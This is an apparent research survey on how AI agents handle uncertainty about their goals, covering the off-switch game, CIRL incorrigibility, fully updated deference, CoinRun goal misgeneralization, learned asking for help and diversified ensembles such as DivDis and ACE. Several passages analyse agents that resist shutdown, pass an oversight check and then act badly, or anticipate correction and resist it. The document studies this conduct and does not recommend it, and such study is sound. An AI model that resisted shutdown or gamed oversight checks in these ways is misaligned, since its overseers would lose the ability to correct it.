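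Human error also weakens the incentive to defer. If the human makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, deferring at p = 0.99 is still better than acting, by about 0.08. At p = 0.999 it is worse by 0.01, even with no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

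Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They want designers to give it the right amount of uncertainty.

An agent trained end to end, like the one in CoinRun, has no explicit probabilities over reward functions to look up, because it assigns probabilities to actions and not to goals.

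### Rewards that no behaviour distinguishes

Some reward functions can't be told apart with any amount of training data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which ones. It models a data source as a function f from reward functions to observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. Whether this matters depends on how the agent will use the reward function. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, so an agent that only needs the best policy can ignore the difference. The paper finds that most kinds of data leave only harmless ambiguity if the agent acts in the environment it learned in.

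That reassurance no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose that in training a certain action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 11 for A and −9 for B. Both average 1, so a planner would behave identically under the two. If in deployment the action always leads to B, it is worth 1 under the first candidate and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's consequences differ between training and deployment, then for any value, some reward function fits the training evidence perfectly and gives the action that average value in deployment. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in this example.

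This is a bigger problem for an agent that must work out the right reward than for one that only has to notice that the question is open. If the posterior includes both candidates, their rewards will differ by 10 as soon as the consequences change, which is the warning the agent needs. But the prior alone still determines their relative probability. A prior that admits every reward function would trigger warnings almost everywhere in a new environment. A narrow prior would trigger fewer, but only because its designers ruled out some possibilities in advance.

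Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity about the reward function if each source resolves something the other leaves open. They recommend collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar gaps within a single one. This is consistent with results from CoinRun, where a few levels with the coin away from its usual place changed what the agents learned.

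### A prior that leaves out the true reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can be uncertain about its goal and still ignore an order to stop. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programming error flips a sign, so the agent values the risky option at 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky option to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so its uncertainty about θ doesn't affect its choice. In 5% of cases the error occurs and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is enough to make it negative whatever the human does.

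Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects shutdown to be worth less than carrying on. The theorem from the off-switch game doesn't apply, since it assumes the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey then made the agent obey the command automatically, and the human could earn 0.9 on average. The problem came back when he gave the agent a way to avoid the state in which the command worked.

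His second example is closer to goal ambiguity. Under one proposed safeguard, the agent follows human instructions for a while and takes over only if its model predicted them accurately. Carey imagines an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then chooses the bad action every time. A CoinRun agent that could not represent the coin separately from the end of the level would pass in the same way.

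A prior that is too narrow can also produce false confidence. In one test, Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a true reward that depended on interactions between features, while the agent assumed a simple weighted sum. The agent became nearly certain of its answer and still performed badly in new environments. When its prior included the interactions, the same kind of questions worked well.

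*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replies that designers should not give zero probability to anything people might actually want. He adds that a small omission may be tolerable. If the true reward is missing but the prior contains one that differs by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. That seems right for omissions that are small in this sense, but a missing lava feature isn't small, and designers can't easily tell which kind of omission they have made. Carey objects that a very broad prior would require reasoning over every possible world and every possible value, which is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations that contain their own mistakes.

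The agent needs a model of human behaviour as well as a list of candidate reward functions, and that model can also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the standard models are inaccurate in most applications, and cites experiments in which this led to large errors in the inferred reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some human values can't be ranked on a single scale, no prior over utility functions includes the correct reward.

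Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify, rather than on the agent's entire prior being free of errors. Other proposals do not base deference on uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* describes one such scheme, by Nayebi, which ranks several objectives in strict order and provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction.

### An agent that has learned all it can

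Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, starts from the fact that an uncertain agent defers in order to learn. In the example above, a robot that moves from p = 0.99 to p = 0.999 stops asking. Yudkowsky points out that an agent can stop deferring while still uncertain, once it expects the benefit of further evidence to be too small to justify gathering it. From then on, it acts on the average of its remaining candidates. If the prior was bad, that average may be far from anything people want, and their protests no longer give the agent new information. A sufficiently capable agent could also anticipate this point and resist shutdown earlier, so that it could finish learning and then pursue the goal it arrived at.

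*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an agent that has concluded that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, but is uncertain which colour that is. It asks, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips over everyone's objections. The agent did question its own goal, but only on the one point its prior left open.

Russell replies that this agent could be certain of a terrible reward function only if someone had given every other reward function a probability of zero. An agent that starts with a broad, weak prior would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. He sees no problem with an agent that refuses to stop because it wants to keep observing, provided that observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, the agent would be unsure whether people would allow it and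 would again have a reason to defer. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write down a prior and an updating rule that end up near human values once the evidence runs out. He argues that even a perfect rule would produce an agent that does the right thing but that people could not correct.

The two are partly arguing about different requirements. If the prior contains the true reward and the evidence can single it out, an agent is right to stop asking questions, since more would only waste people's time. The objection therefore applies mainly when the prior omits the true reward or no available evidence separates the candidates. Carey and Skalse and colleagues describe these problems, which become permanent once the agent has finished learning. A reward posterior also doesn't meet Yudkowsky's stronger demand, that an agent accept correction even when it has considered all the evidence and concluded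 that the correction is a mistake.

*The Off-Switch Game* anticipates part of the objection. In its model, the human's decision is the only source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### When the posterior is itself learned

Most modern agents are neural networks trained by gradual adjustment, and in 2022 *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* said that such training had no natural place for uncertainty about the reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) have since found one in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that only its partner, a human or a program imitating one, can see. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, too many to list.

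The first assistant, trained end to end with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, placed between 0% and 7% of the house, depending on the version. Because most of its early guesses were wrong and earned penalties, it learned to build little or nothing. It was just as passive when the right move was obvious, which suggests that it wasn't being cautious.

AssistanceZero has a network with separate outputs for the assistant's actions, the value of the situation, the human's next action and the goal. The goal output gives a probability for each type of block at each location, and a planner uses these probabilities to search for good moves. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from about 200 to 158. In a study with real people, participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with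 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke a misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others that were wrong for the same reason.

So a trained network can hold a useful reward posterior, because the blueprint changed in every training episode and the goal output was scored on the probability it gave to the correct one. This training rewards accurate doubt, contrary to the third step of the objection that an agent can't flag its own wrong goal. But, as with the order of the coloured spheres, it does so only for features that varied in training. If every training house had a roof, the network would learn to be nearly certain about roofs and would start building one even for a user who wanted an open courtyard. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on new houses from the same collection as the training houses,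 so their results don't show how the posterior behaves outside that range.

They also tried removing the planner after training and letting the action output choose moves by itself. The assistant built 27.3% of the house, as good a result as with the planner. Removing the planner saves a lot of computation, but it means that the deployed assistant need not consult its goal probabilities. The assistant acts as if it were using a posterior over goals, and training produced that match on familiar houses. On an unfamiliar one, the goal output might spread its probability widely while the action output keeps building, much as the CoinRun agent's critic and its choice of actions diverged at the wall. Designers who keep the goal output running could at least watch for that gap.

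## The case that a trained policy can learn when to ask

AssistanceZero built as much of the house without its planner as with it, so the network that chose its moves didn't need the goal probabilities. This suggests that designers could simply train an ordinary policy on episodes with different goals. The policy would infer the current goal itself and use reward to learn when a question is worth asking.

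In a modified version of CoinRun, the designers secretly pick either the coin or the right-hand end of the level as the goal at the start of each episode. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it reached the chosen goal and 0 otherwise. It can also ask a mentor which goal applies, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

When the coin is at the end of the level, the agent reaches the coin and the end together, so it earns 1 without asking and 0.9 if it asks. When the coin is elsewhere, guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking earns 0.9. The policy that earns the most therefore asks only when the coin is elsewhere. Training pushes the agent towards that policy, even though nobody has specified a probability for either goal. This game is a counterexample to the objection that training never rewards an agent for keeping track of goals it does not pursue.

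### Networks that behave like Bayesian learners

The general version of this argument comes from research on meta-learning, in which a network with a memory trains on many short tasks that differ in some hidden way. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new task only through what it stores in memory. Theorists had argued that the best network of this kind must act like a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with the right prior over tasks, updates it on the evidence, and makes the choice with the highest expected reward.

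Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the next toss of a biased coin. The other four were repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where the agent has to balance trying both against playing the one that looks better. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from Bayes-optimal agents in what they predicted and how much they earned.

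The researchers also compared each network's memory with the summary a Bayesian would keep for the same task, which for predicting a coin is just the number of heads and tails so far. They fitted a translation from the network's memory to that summary, and the translated summaries led to nearly the same outputs, so a policy can apparently hold a posterior that no one designed. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details such as the order of the tosses.

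The prior in such a network comes from its training tasks. Suppose the coins in training had biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads is then (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.8 after three heads in a row. If every coin in training was fair, the best estimate stays at 0.5, even after twenty heads in a row. A network trained on fair coins could have the same memory and learn by the same method, but counting heads would not improve its estimates in training.

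Mikulik and colleagues note that their result holds only if the network can represent the Bayes-optimal policy and training arrives at it. Training can fail to do so even when the goal varies in every episode, as it did for Laidlaw and colleagues' PPO-trained assistant. AssistanceZero, by contrast, had a goal output and a planner to guide its training. An explicit posterior may therefore help train a policy that no longer needs one afterwards.

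### When the true task is partly hidden

In ordinary CoinRun, the designers have one fixed goal in mind, but the agent still faces a hidden goal in a sense, because its training levels don't settle what will earn reward in other levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) formalize this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They start with a prior over possible environments and update it on what happened in the training levels. In their model, each new episode takes place in an environment drawn from the resulting posterior, and the agent isn't told which. They call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. They prove that if the prior is right, a policy's average score in the epistemic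 POMDP equals its expected score in deployment.

Their main example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works in 95% of zoos, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. Suppose it then misreads one new map in five. It would do better to look through the windows, but it has learned not to, because that was the worse choice in training.

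Asking a mentor is a similar choice. A question wastes 0.1 if the goal is certainly the coin or certainly the end of the level, so asking is worthwhile only for an agent that doesn't know which is the goal. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. An agent that learns the best policy for any one of those environments will never ask.

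They also demonstrate the problem in an experiment where an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess until it got the right one. When the trained agent was wrong about a new picture, it kept making the same guess. A version that never repeated a rejected answer did better on new pictures, although both had scored equally well in training. The DeepMind agent that followed its misleading guide from penalty to penalty made much the same mistake.

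Ghosh and colleagues propose a practical remedy called LEEP, which trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each one for departing from a combination of all four. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided the decline.

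LEEP would probably not help with the misplaced coin. The coin is at the right-hand end of every original CoinRun training level, so "go right" fits any selection of those levels perfectly. The theorem covers the misplaced coin if the prior includes both "go right" and "get the coin", but the training levels can't supply such a prior. The designers would have to supply it, as they do for an agent with an explicit reward posterior.

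### Goals that never varied

The penalty for asking determines how much the goal must vary for an agent to benefit from asking. In the modified CoinRun, suppose the designers choose the end of the level as the goal in a fraction ε of episodes and the coin in the rest. When the coin is not at the end of the level, an agent that goes for the coin without asking earns an average reward of 1 − ε. An agent that asks still earns 0.9, so asking is better only if ε is above 0.1.

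Designers can lower this threshold by setting a larger penalty for reaching the wrong goal. With a penalty of 10 points, going for the coin earns 1 − 11ε on average, so asking is better once ε exceeds about 0.009. But if ε is zero, no penalty is large enough, because the agent never incurs it. Each question in training then lowers the reward by 0.1 with no benefit, so the agent learns not to ask. The same happens if the goal varies but the coin is always at the end, since the agent would earn 1 whichever goal is correct.

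Variation can also be present in training but too rare. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world with monsters. It could also pick up shields, which protected it from attack but earned no reward. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had contained the relevant evidence, since apples earned reward and shields never did. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, did not have this problem.

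A trained policy therefore learns to ask about the kinds of doubt that mattered often enough in training. This is useful when the goal differs between users or episodes, as with the Minecraft blueprints, but less useful when the designer has one goal in mind. To train an agent to ask whether it should pursue the coin or the end of the level, the designer has to think of both goals and build levels that separate them. The designer could then remove the ambiguity by rewarding the coin in those levels, instead of training the agent to ask.

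The remaining ambiguities are those nobody thought of, and many are possible. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay the same throughout any training run. For example, there may be no pandemic or major world war, and clean water may be cheap. The case for learned asking is strongest if an agent that has practised asking about many kinds of ambiguity will also ask about kinds it has not encountered.

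### Caution that carries over to something new

There is some evidence that a trained policy can learn when to ask. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) address a limitation of Bayes-optimal agents, which treat a probability of one half the same way whether it is a guess or based on long experience. The researchers wanted agents that act differently when they lack knowledge.

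Their agents chose between two urns of coloured marbles. A green marble was worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. The researchers trained 20 networks on these three colours, then trained another to make the final choice. This last network received only the average and the spread of the 20 networks' estimates, not the contents of the urns. The spread measured how much the 20 networks disagreed. The last network's training also included blue marbles, which the 20 networks had never encountered and therefore disagreed about.

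In the test, one urn held only white marbles and the other contained yellow ones, which were new to all the networks. The agent tended to avoid urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost it points in training, and to choose those urns if blue marbles had earned it points. A similar agent that walked around a grid picking up marbles treated new grey ones the same way. The agents had learned a general response to disagreement and applied it to a colour they had never seen.

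An agent might learn to ask for help in the same way if asking were one of its available actions. But the agent's response to unfamiliar things depended entirely on how they had turned out in training, and an agent that had usually benefited from them would become bold. Grau-Moya and colleagues also warn against giving the final network the situation itself as input, because it might then learn to ignore the disagreement and be no help when something new appears.

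The yellow marbles were also an easier case than the misplaced coin, because separately trained networks are likely to disagree about a colour they have never seen. They could all have learned to go right, though, and so might not disagree about a familiar coin in an unfamiliar place.

### Plaut's programme

Some researchers would rather not leave the decision to ask entirely to training. Plaut proposes agents that recognise unfamiliar situations, ask a mentor what to do, and take a safe default action when no mentor is available. He argues that training can't cover every situation an agent will meet, and that people can't watch every agent all the time. If agents request supervision when they need it, one person could perhaps supervise many of them.

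The theory behind this programme deals with mistakes that can't be undone. Most learning algorithms with guarantees work by trying everything and seeing what happens. In Plaut's example of how this can fail, an agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without risking low reward forever, so it needs another source of information.

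Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a mentor as that source. In their model, every action carries some chance of catastrophe, which the agent never observes. They define regret as the mentor's probability of getting through the whole period safely minus the agent's. Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions so that the agent learns nothing about one region from an answer in another.

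A positive result is possible if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and belongs to a set of policies the agent knows in advance. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight based on how well it has matched the mentor's answers so far.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability, whatever the situation, and updates the weights.
3. When it does not ask, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher weights, and notes which action that candidate recommends.
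4. It compares the current situation with stored ones in which the mentor took the same action. If even the closest is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

As the period gets longer, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn reward in an environment their actions can permanently change. The result described earlier, that lost reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, comes from this paper.

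The second step of the algorithm partly answers the objection that a confident agent will not flag ambiguity, because it has the agent ask questions at random, regardless of its confidence. The agent will eventually ask in a CoinRun level with a misplaced coin, learn that the mentor jumps, and give "go right" a lower weight. Random questions can come too late to prevent the first mistake, but in the proof, the familiarity check in the fourth step limits the harm from each mistake.

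Unlike the agents in the original dispute, the algorithm also starts without a trained goal and explicitly keeps many candidate policies. The theorem is therefore better evidence for keeping alternatives and asking about them than for the claim that an ordinary policy can notice it has only one.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation and T is the number of steps, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million steps, ignoring all other factors, this gives:

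| Quantities describing a situation | Share of steps with a question | Added probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

These are upper limits, and an agent might do much better in practice. But the agents that Ghosh and colleagues trained saw screens of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 quantities. With that many quantities, the bound allows a question on practically every step. A useful guarantee would need a description of the screen with far fewer quantities.

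### Similar pictures, different goals

The fourth step relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let x be the current situation, x′ an earlier one, m(x) the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in x. The assumption is that for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Under this assumption, an agent can't lose much by copying what the mentor did in a similar situation, so the distance between the two situations is a measure of risk.

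In CoinRun, the similarity between screens can be a poor guide to when to ask. Suppose an agent has watched a mentor play the original training levels and now meets a coin on a ledge. Under its favoured policy, it would go right. It searches its memory for similar screens on which the mentor went right and finds one that differs by only a few pixels, so it doesn't ask. But if it goes right, it loses the whole reward. The inequality, which limits the loss to L times the distance between the screens, still holds if L is large enough. If the screens are 0.01 apart and the loss is 1, L must be at least 100. But the bound on regret grows in proportion to L, so a large L makes the guarantee weak.

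The distance can be measured between encodings of the inputs instead of between their pixels. Plaut gives the example of a medical scan on which a spot of 3.1 mm is far more dangerous than one of 3 mm, and suggests that a good encoding would place the two far apart. For CoinRun, a suitable encoding would record the gap between the coin and the end of the level. But a designer who knew to include that gap would already have spotted the ambiguity. The designer could instead use the encoding learned by the agent's own network, but the gap was the same in every training level, so representing it would not have helped the agent during training.

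Plaut says it is an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure distance suitably. He also reports that several of these methods did no better in CoinRun than asking at random.

### Acting without a mentor

Plaut describes a second theorem, proved with Sarah Liaw, for agents with no one to ask. The agent has learned a policy and must decide at each step whether to follow it or abstain. Abstaining earns 0. Following the policy earns a positive reward in very familiar situations but could be disastrous in strange ones. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure how far a situation is from the familiar ones and that reward changes only gradually with that distance. For example, if following the policy earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, following it is safe up to a distance of 0.5.

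The agent explores outwards from what it knows, abstains where it has found bad results, and always abstains in very unfamiliar situations. Its total loss compared with the best possible choices grows more slowly than time. This result requires that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the agent observes the true reward whenever it acts. A misplaced coin causes the same difficulty as before, because the level looks familiar and the agent would follow its policy.

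Language models can abstain without extra training. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 models carried out 144 tasks with simulated tools. A prompt that told them when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the call for caution may have caused some of the improvement. The models were also judging whether a task was risky, which doesn't require doubting their own goals.

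### Asking can misgeneralize too

An agent that learns when to ask may learn the wrong rule. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to avoid states they couldn't recover from, such as when they had pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they ended up in one. As a result, the robots needed less human intervention. But they learned to ask when they were stuck, and that rule wouldn't prompt an agent to ask while it was making steady progress towards the wrong goal.

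The clearest example of a wrong rule is still Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2. This happened in a test where Shah and colleagues gave the model expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

Every worked example in Gopher's prompt had exactly two unknowns, but Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three. It had evidently learned a more sophisticated rule than "ask twice", though it still made mistakes when there was nothing to ask.

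This is weak evidence about how often such failures happen. Gopher dates from 2021, a current model would be unlikely to fail on 6 + 2, and the researchers were looking for a failure. A few examples without unknowns might well have corrected it. Gopher's success with one and three unknowns even gives some support to learned asking, since it applied the rule correctly to two cases it had not been shown. Shah and colleagues found something similar in their own version of CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in the level.

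Gopher's mistake was also the less dangerous kind, because a pointless question is annoying and people notice it at once. If an agent fails to ask about a goal it has wrong, people may not notice until the harm is done. Designers can push an agent towards asking too much by reducing the penalty for each question. In the modified CoinRun, cutting the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 means that asking increases expected reward once the less likely goal applies in more than 1% of episodes, instead of 10%. Asking about a goal that never applied still lowers the reward. If designers reward the question itself, the agent will learn to ask in every level, and its questions will no longer indicate which levels are ambiguous.

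## The case for separate models trained to disagree

Designers who don't trust an agent to decide when to ask can instead compare several models and have the agent ask whenever the models disagree. Shah and colleagues suggested representing every function that does well on the training data, and named two ways to approximate that set: a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same data.

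An ensemble of policies can reveal ambiguity in the learned goal even when every policy is confident, because the policies can choose different actions. This works only if at least one policy has learned a different goal from the others, and the main difficulty is producing that policy.

### Why an ordinary ensemble tends to agree

The members of an ordinary ensemble usually differ only in chance details of training, such as their random starting weights. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out that every member has the same bias towards simple functions, so training tends to lead them all to the same solution. On a toy problem with three input features, independently trained networks all relied on roughly the same mix of the three.

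*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) notes that a designer who asks people to label only the examples a model is unsure about may skip the ones that would correct it, because the model can be wrongly confident about those. Collecting more of the same data may not help either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the training environments don't differ in how the misleading feature relates to the label, the intended feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

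A rough calculation shows how large an ordinary ensemble might have to be before its models disagree. Suppose each training run has a 2% chance of learning the intended goal and otherwise learns the same proxy. The chance that at least one of n independent runs learns the intended goal is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 9.6% for five runs and 64% for fifty. It takes 149 runs to reach 95%.

Even then, only about three of the 149 models would disagree with the rest, which would barely change the average, so the designers would have to ask whenever even one model disagreed. If each model also independently makes an unrelated slip in 1% of ordinary situations, at least one will slip, and trigger a question, in 78% of those situations. If a training run has no chance of finding the intended goal, no number of runs is enough. In CoinRun, a detector built on an ordinary ensemble failed.

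### Making the models disagree on purpose

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains for disagreement directly. Their running example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The method works as follows:

1. The designers build one network with a shared backbone, which turns an image into features, and several heads, which are small final layers that each turn those features into a prediction.
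2. They train every head to label the training images correctly. A head that goes by the animal and a head that goes by the background can both do this perfectly.
3. They also collect unlabelled images of the kind the classifier will meet in use, including some cows on sand, and penalise any two heads whose predictions on these images are statistically dependent.
4. They rank the unlabelled images by how far apart the heads' predictions are, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

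The first three steps minimise a single loss:

L = Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The first term is the usual penalty for mislabelling training images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The last term keeps each head's overall proportion of cows and camels close to an expected value. Without it, a head could avoid the second penalty by labelling every unlabelled image a cow.

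Suppose the unlabelled images show cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers. The mutual information between the two heads is 1 bit if both classify by background, and zero if one classifies by animal and the other by background. It is also 1 bit if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first. That second head would disagree with the first on every image without using any new feature, which is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence instead of simply rewarding disagreement.

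An ambiguity detector needs a signal like the ranking in the fourth step, which puts a cow on sand near the top and a cow on grass near the bottom, even if both photographs are new.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every mismatched picture from the training data, so the background alone predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. Using the labelling step to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%. The extra labels therefore helped little when the models had not been trained to disagree.

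DivDis also needed few labels: with four from the new setting, it outperformed two methods that retrained on 128. In another test, each input joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle, and in training either one predicted the label. When the two no longer always indicated the same label, standard methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got over 75% right. One label was enough to choose the better head. A map of the image regions behind each prediction showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person could have chosen between them from the map alone.

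The problem also arises outside toy datasets. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to recognise the drain and then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

DivDis was designed for classifiers, but the same idea can apply to an agent's reward. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They knew of no earlier use of diversification in reinforcement learning.

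ACE first learned from the ordinary training levels which situations earned a reward. Its input was the last two frames of the game and a grey bar whose shade encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It mostly moved right, received no reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

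A person can settle which is correct by comparing two images, one that scores highly on each function, and picking the one with the coin. This provides one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that received no human answer and maximised the average of the two functions. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

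| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| ACE, with one human answer | 71.70% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both functions | 65.42% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% |

The ACE agent beat the crude program by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the standard agent. The ACE agent also went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind.

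This is the most direct evidence that designers can recover the intended goal in CoinRun after training that never distinguished it from the proxy. It also eases the worry that every candidate might imply going right because nothing in training separates the coin from the wall. But the success depended on recordings from the test levels, which an agent meeting its first misplaced coin would not have. The standard agent also had no extra training in the new levels, so practice there may account for some of the gain. A standard agent given the same 100,000 steps with "reach the end" as its reward would have been a useful comparison.

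The experiment also did not test detection. Armstrong and colleagues asked the person to choose between the two functions once, for all the levels together. They did not report whether the functions agreed in new but harmless levels, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They called ACE a proprietary algorithm and did not publish its details in that paper, which makes the CoinRun result hard for outsiders to check.

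### How much disagreement to ask for

A later paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), did publish a loss function for ACE, though it marks the method "patent pending" and applies it to image and text classifiers instead of CoinRun. It starts from a weakness in the earlier methods, each of which assumes a particular amount of disagreement in the unlabelled data.

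DivDis works best when the candidate features are unrelated in the unlabelled data. Suppose that only 10% of the unlabelled photographs show an animal on the wrong background. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background, the pair the designers want, would then agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information would be about 0.53 bits, so the loss would push them towards independence. Two fully independent heads that each call half the images cows would disagree on half of them. Since only 10% of the images are truly ambiguous, at least four in five of those disagreements would be false alarms.

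D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models one after another to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples. It makes an even stronger assumption, because it works best when the intended feature and the misleading one predict opposite labels for every unlabelled example.

ACE instead asks the designers for a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the candidates should disagree. With two heads and answers 0 and 1, training repeats these steps:

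1. For each unlabelled example x, calculate the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, which is p₁(0 | x) × p₂(1 | x).
2. Select the examples with the highest values, up to the required number, and add −log p₁(0 | x) − log p₂(1 | x) to the loss for each, averaged over the selected examples.
3. Do the same for the opposite pattern, in which the first head answers 1 and the second answers 0.

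With 1,000 unlabelled examples and a minimum disagreement rate of 10%, each pattern of disagreement gets 50 examples, and the remaining 900 add nothing to this part of the loss. Training therefore sharpens the small differences that already exist between the heads, without forcing the heads to disagree on every example.

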